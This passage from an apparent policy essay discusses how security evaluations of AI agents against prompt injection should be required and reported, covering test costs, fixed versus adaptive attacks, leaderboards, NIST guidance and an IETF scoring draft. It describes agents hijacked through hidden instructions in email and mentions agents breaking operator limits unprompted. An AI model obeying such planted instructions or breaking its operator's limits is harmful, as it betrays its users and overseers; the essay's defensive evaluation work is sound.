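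The statement about inputs would burden hardly anyone, but a general duty to run attack tests could do harm. If a run costs $1, the email test costs up to $1,100, compared with $100 for the clean errands alone. A group that compares five agents would pay up to $5,500. Skilled labour could cost much more than the runs, especially for a team that has never run such tests.

Tying the duty to authors' claims avoids most of this, since a small group can publish a planning method without claiming that it is secure. The conference would have to tell reviewers not to reject a paper just because its authors wrote "not tested". Otherwise, reviewers might start demanding attack tests from everyone, and authors would learn to describe their threat models vaguely.

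The requirement would still be somewhat unfair, because a large company could afford the testing needed to claim that its agent is secure, while a university group with an equally good agent could not. Benchmark designers could reduce this unfairness by publishing attacks and scoring programs that others can run, and funders could pay for shared teams of attackers. But lowering the standard of evidence for small groups would be a mistake, because an insecure agent is just as dangerous when a university builds it.

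### Would it freeze one set of attacks?

This is the most serious objection, because standards need tests that people can repeat, while a good attacker keeps changing. In the IETF draft, for example, Han and colleagues tell testers to alter text with a program called TextFooler for one measure and to use jailbreaks from a collection called JailbreakHub for another. They also restrict standardised evaluations to inputs that testers can control and reproduce. Developers who know which attacks will be used can train their agents to withstand them without making the agents much safer against anything else.

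Besides fixed attacks, the draft by Han and colleagues calls for attacks that evolve in response to the system. But it doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker should get for each measure, so two testers could both follow the draft and allow very different numbers of attempts.

A conference could let authors choose their own attacks but require them to report the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the method for revising attacks and the date of the test. A public set of old attacks would still be useful as a minimum, like a test that new software hasn't brought back old bugs. Authors who claim that a defence works would also have to try adaptive attacks, as researchers on image classifiers learned to do.

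This flexibility makes results harder to compare. Li and colleagues suggest that the field agree on eight to ten benchmarks that everyone runs. That would make results comparable, but developers could tune their agents to those benchmarks. Abdelnabi and colleagues also list staleness among the main weaknesses of security benchmarks. A reasonable compromise is to compare agents on a common set of benchmarks that maintainers regularly replace, and to keep some of the attacks secret until after the test.

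### Leaderboards, funders and buyers

Most commercial agents never go through conference peer review, but some appear on leaderboards. A leaderboard's operator could add a column showing whether anyone has attacked each agent, with the date and the number of attempts. The operator could also run the attacks itself, which would spare small groups the work and make it possible to keep the attacks secret. However, developers who expect a poor result might submit their agents to a less demanding leaderboard.

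Funders could require grant reports to include a statement about inputs, and could fund attack tests as a separate budget item. Paying for the tests directly would address their cost better than any conference rule could. Whether it would change what researchers report is unknown, as is the effect of a new leaderboard column.

Buyers have the strongest reason to ask, because their mail and money are at risk, but many seem unprepared. According to a 2025 World Economic Forum survey that Gekker and colleagues cite, only 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them. The survey covers AI tools in general, and practice may have improved since. A buyer without much expertise could still ask a seller for the statement and the three rates from the email example. If enough large customers asked, secure products would have an advantage that, by Anderson's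 used-car argument, they usually lack.

### NIST and the IETF

The US standards agency NIST can give researchers a common vocabulary for threat models, though it can't make them state one. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI (2026), asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents. The centre is now called CAISSI, because the US government now uses "super intelligence" (SI) for what most people call AI.

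On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that shares its title with the 2020 interview study mentioned earlier. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. It also has an index of these attacks, so an author could cite an entry instead of inventing a name for an attack, and a reviewer could look it up. The public can comment until 18 December and could suggest that the final version include the number of attempts.

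Other NIST guidance helps when the agent itself is the adversary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one where an agent breaks its operator's limits through significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. This gives authors a clear way to distinguish an agent that breaks limits on its own from one that an attacker has hijacked. The ten practices are voluntary and cover incidents during training and evaluation, not the design of benchmarks.

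The IETF draft comes closer to a product rating, but it has much less authority. China Mobile employees wrote it, anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expires on 6 January 2027. It scores each of its 55 measures, which fall into four groups, as the percentage of test cases passed, then combines the scores into a weighted average out of 100.

An average is a poor summary of security. Suppose all the weights are equal and an agent passes every test except the one for hidden instructions, where it fails every case. That test is one of 14 in its group, so the group's score is about 92.9 and the total is

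(92.9 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4 ≈ 98.2.

Anyone who can send this agent an email can control it, yet it scores 98 out of 100. The draft includes a partial safeguard: an agent with a medium-risk or high-risk defect can't be labeled "low risk", whatever its score. Han and colleagues also warn that people may mistake a high score for absolute security, and advise evaluators to publish the test conditions with the score.

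The number of test cases also matters. In the draft's example evaluation of the agent OpenClaw, the entry for resisting hidden instructions gives a score of 66.7 points but not the number of cases behind it. If OpenClaw passed two of three cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is about 9% to 99%. If it passed 200 of 300, the interval is about 61% to 72%.
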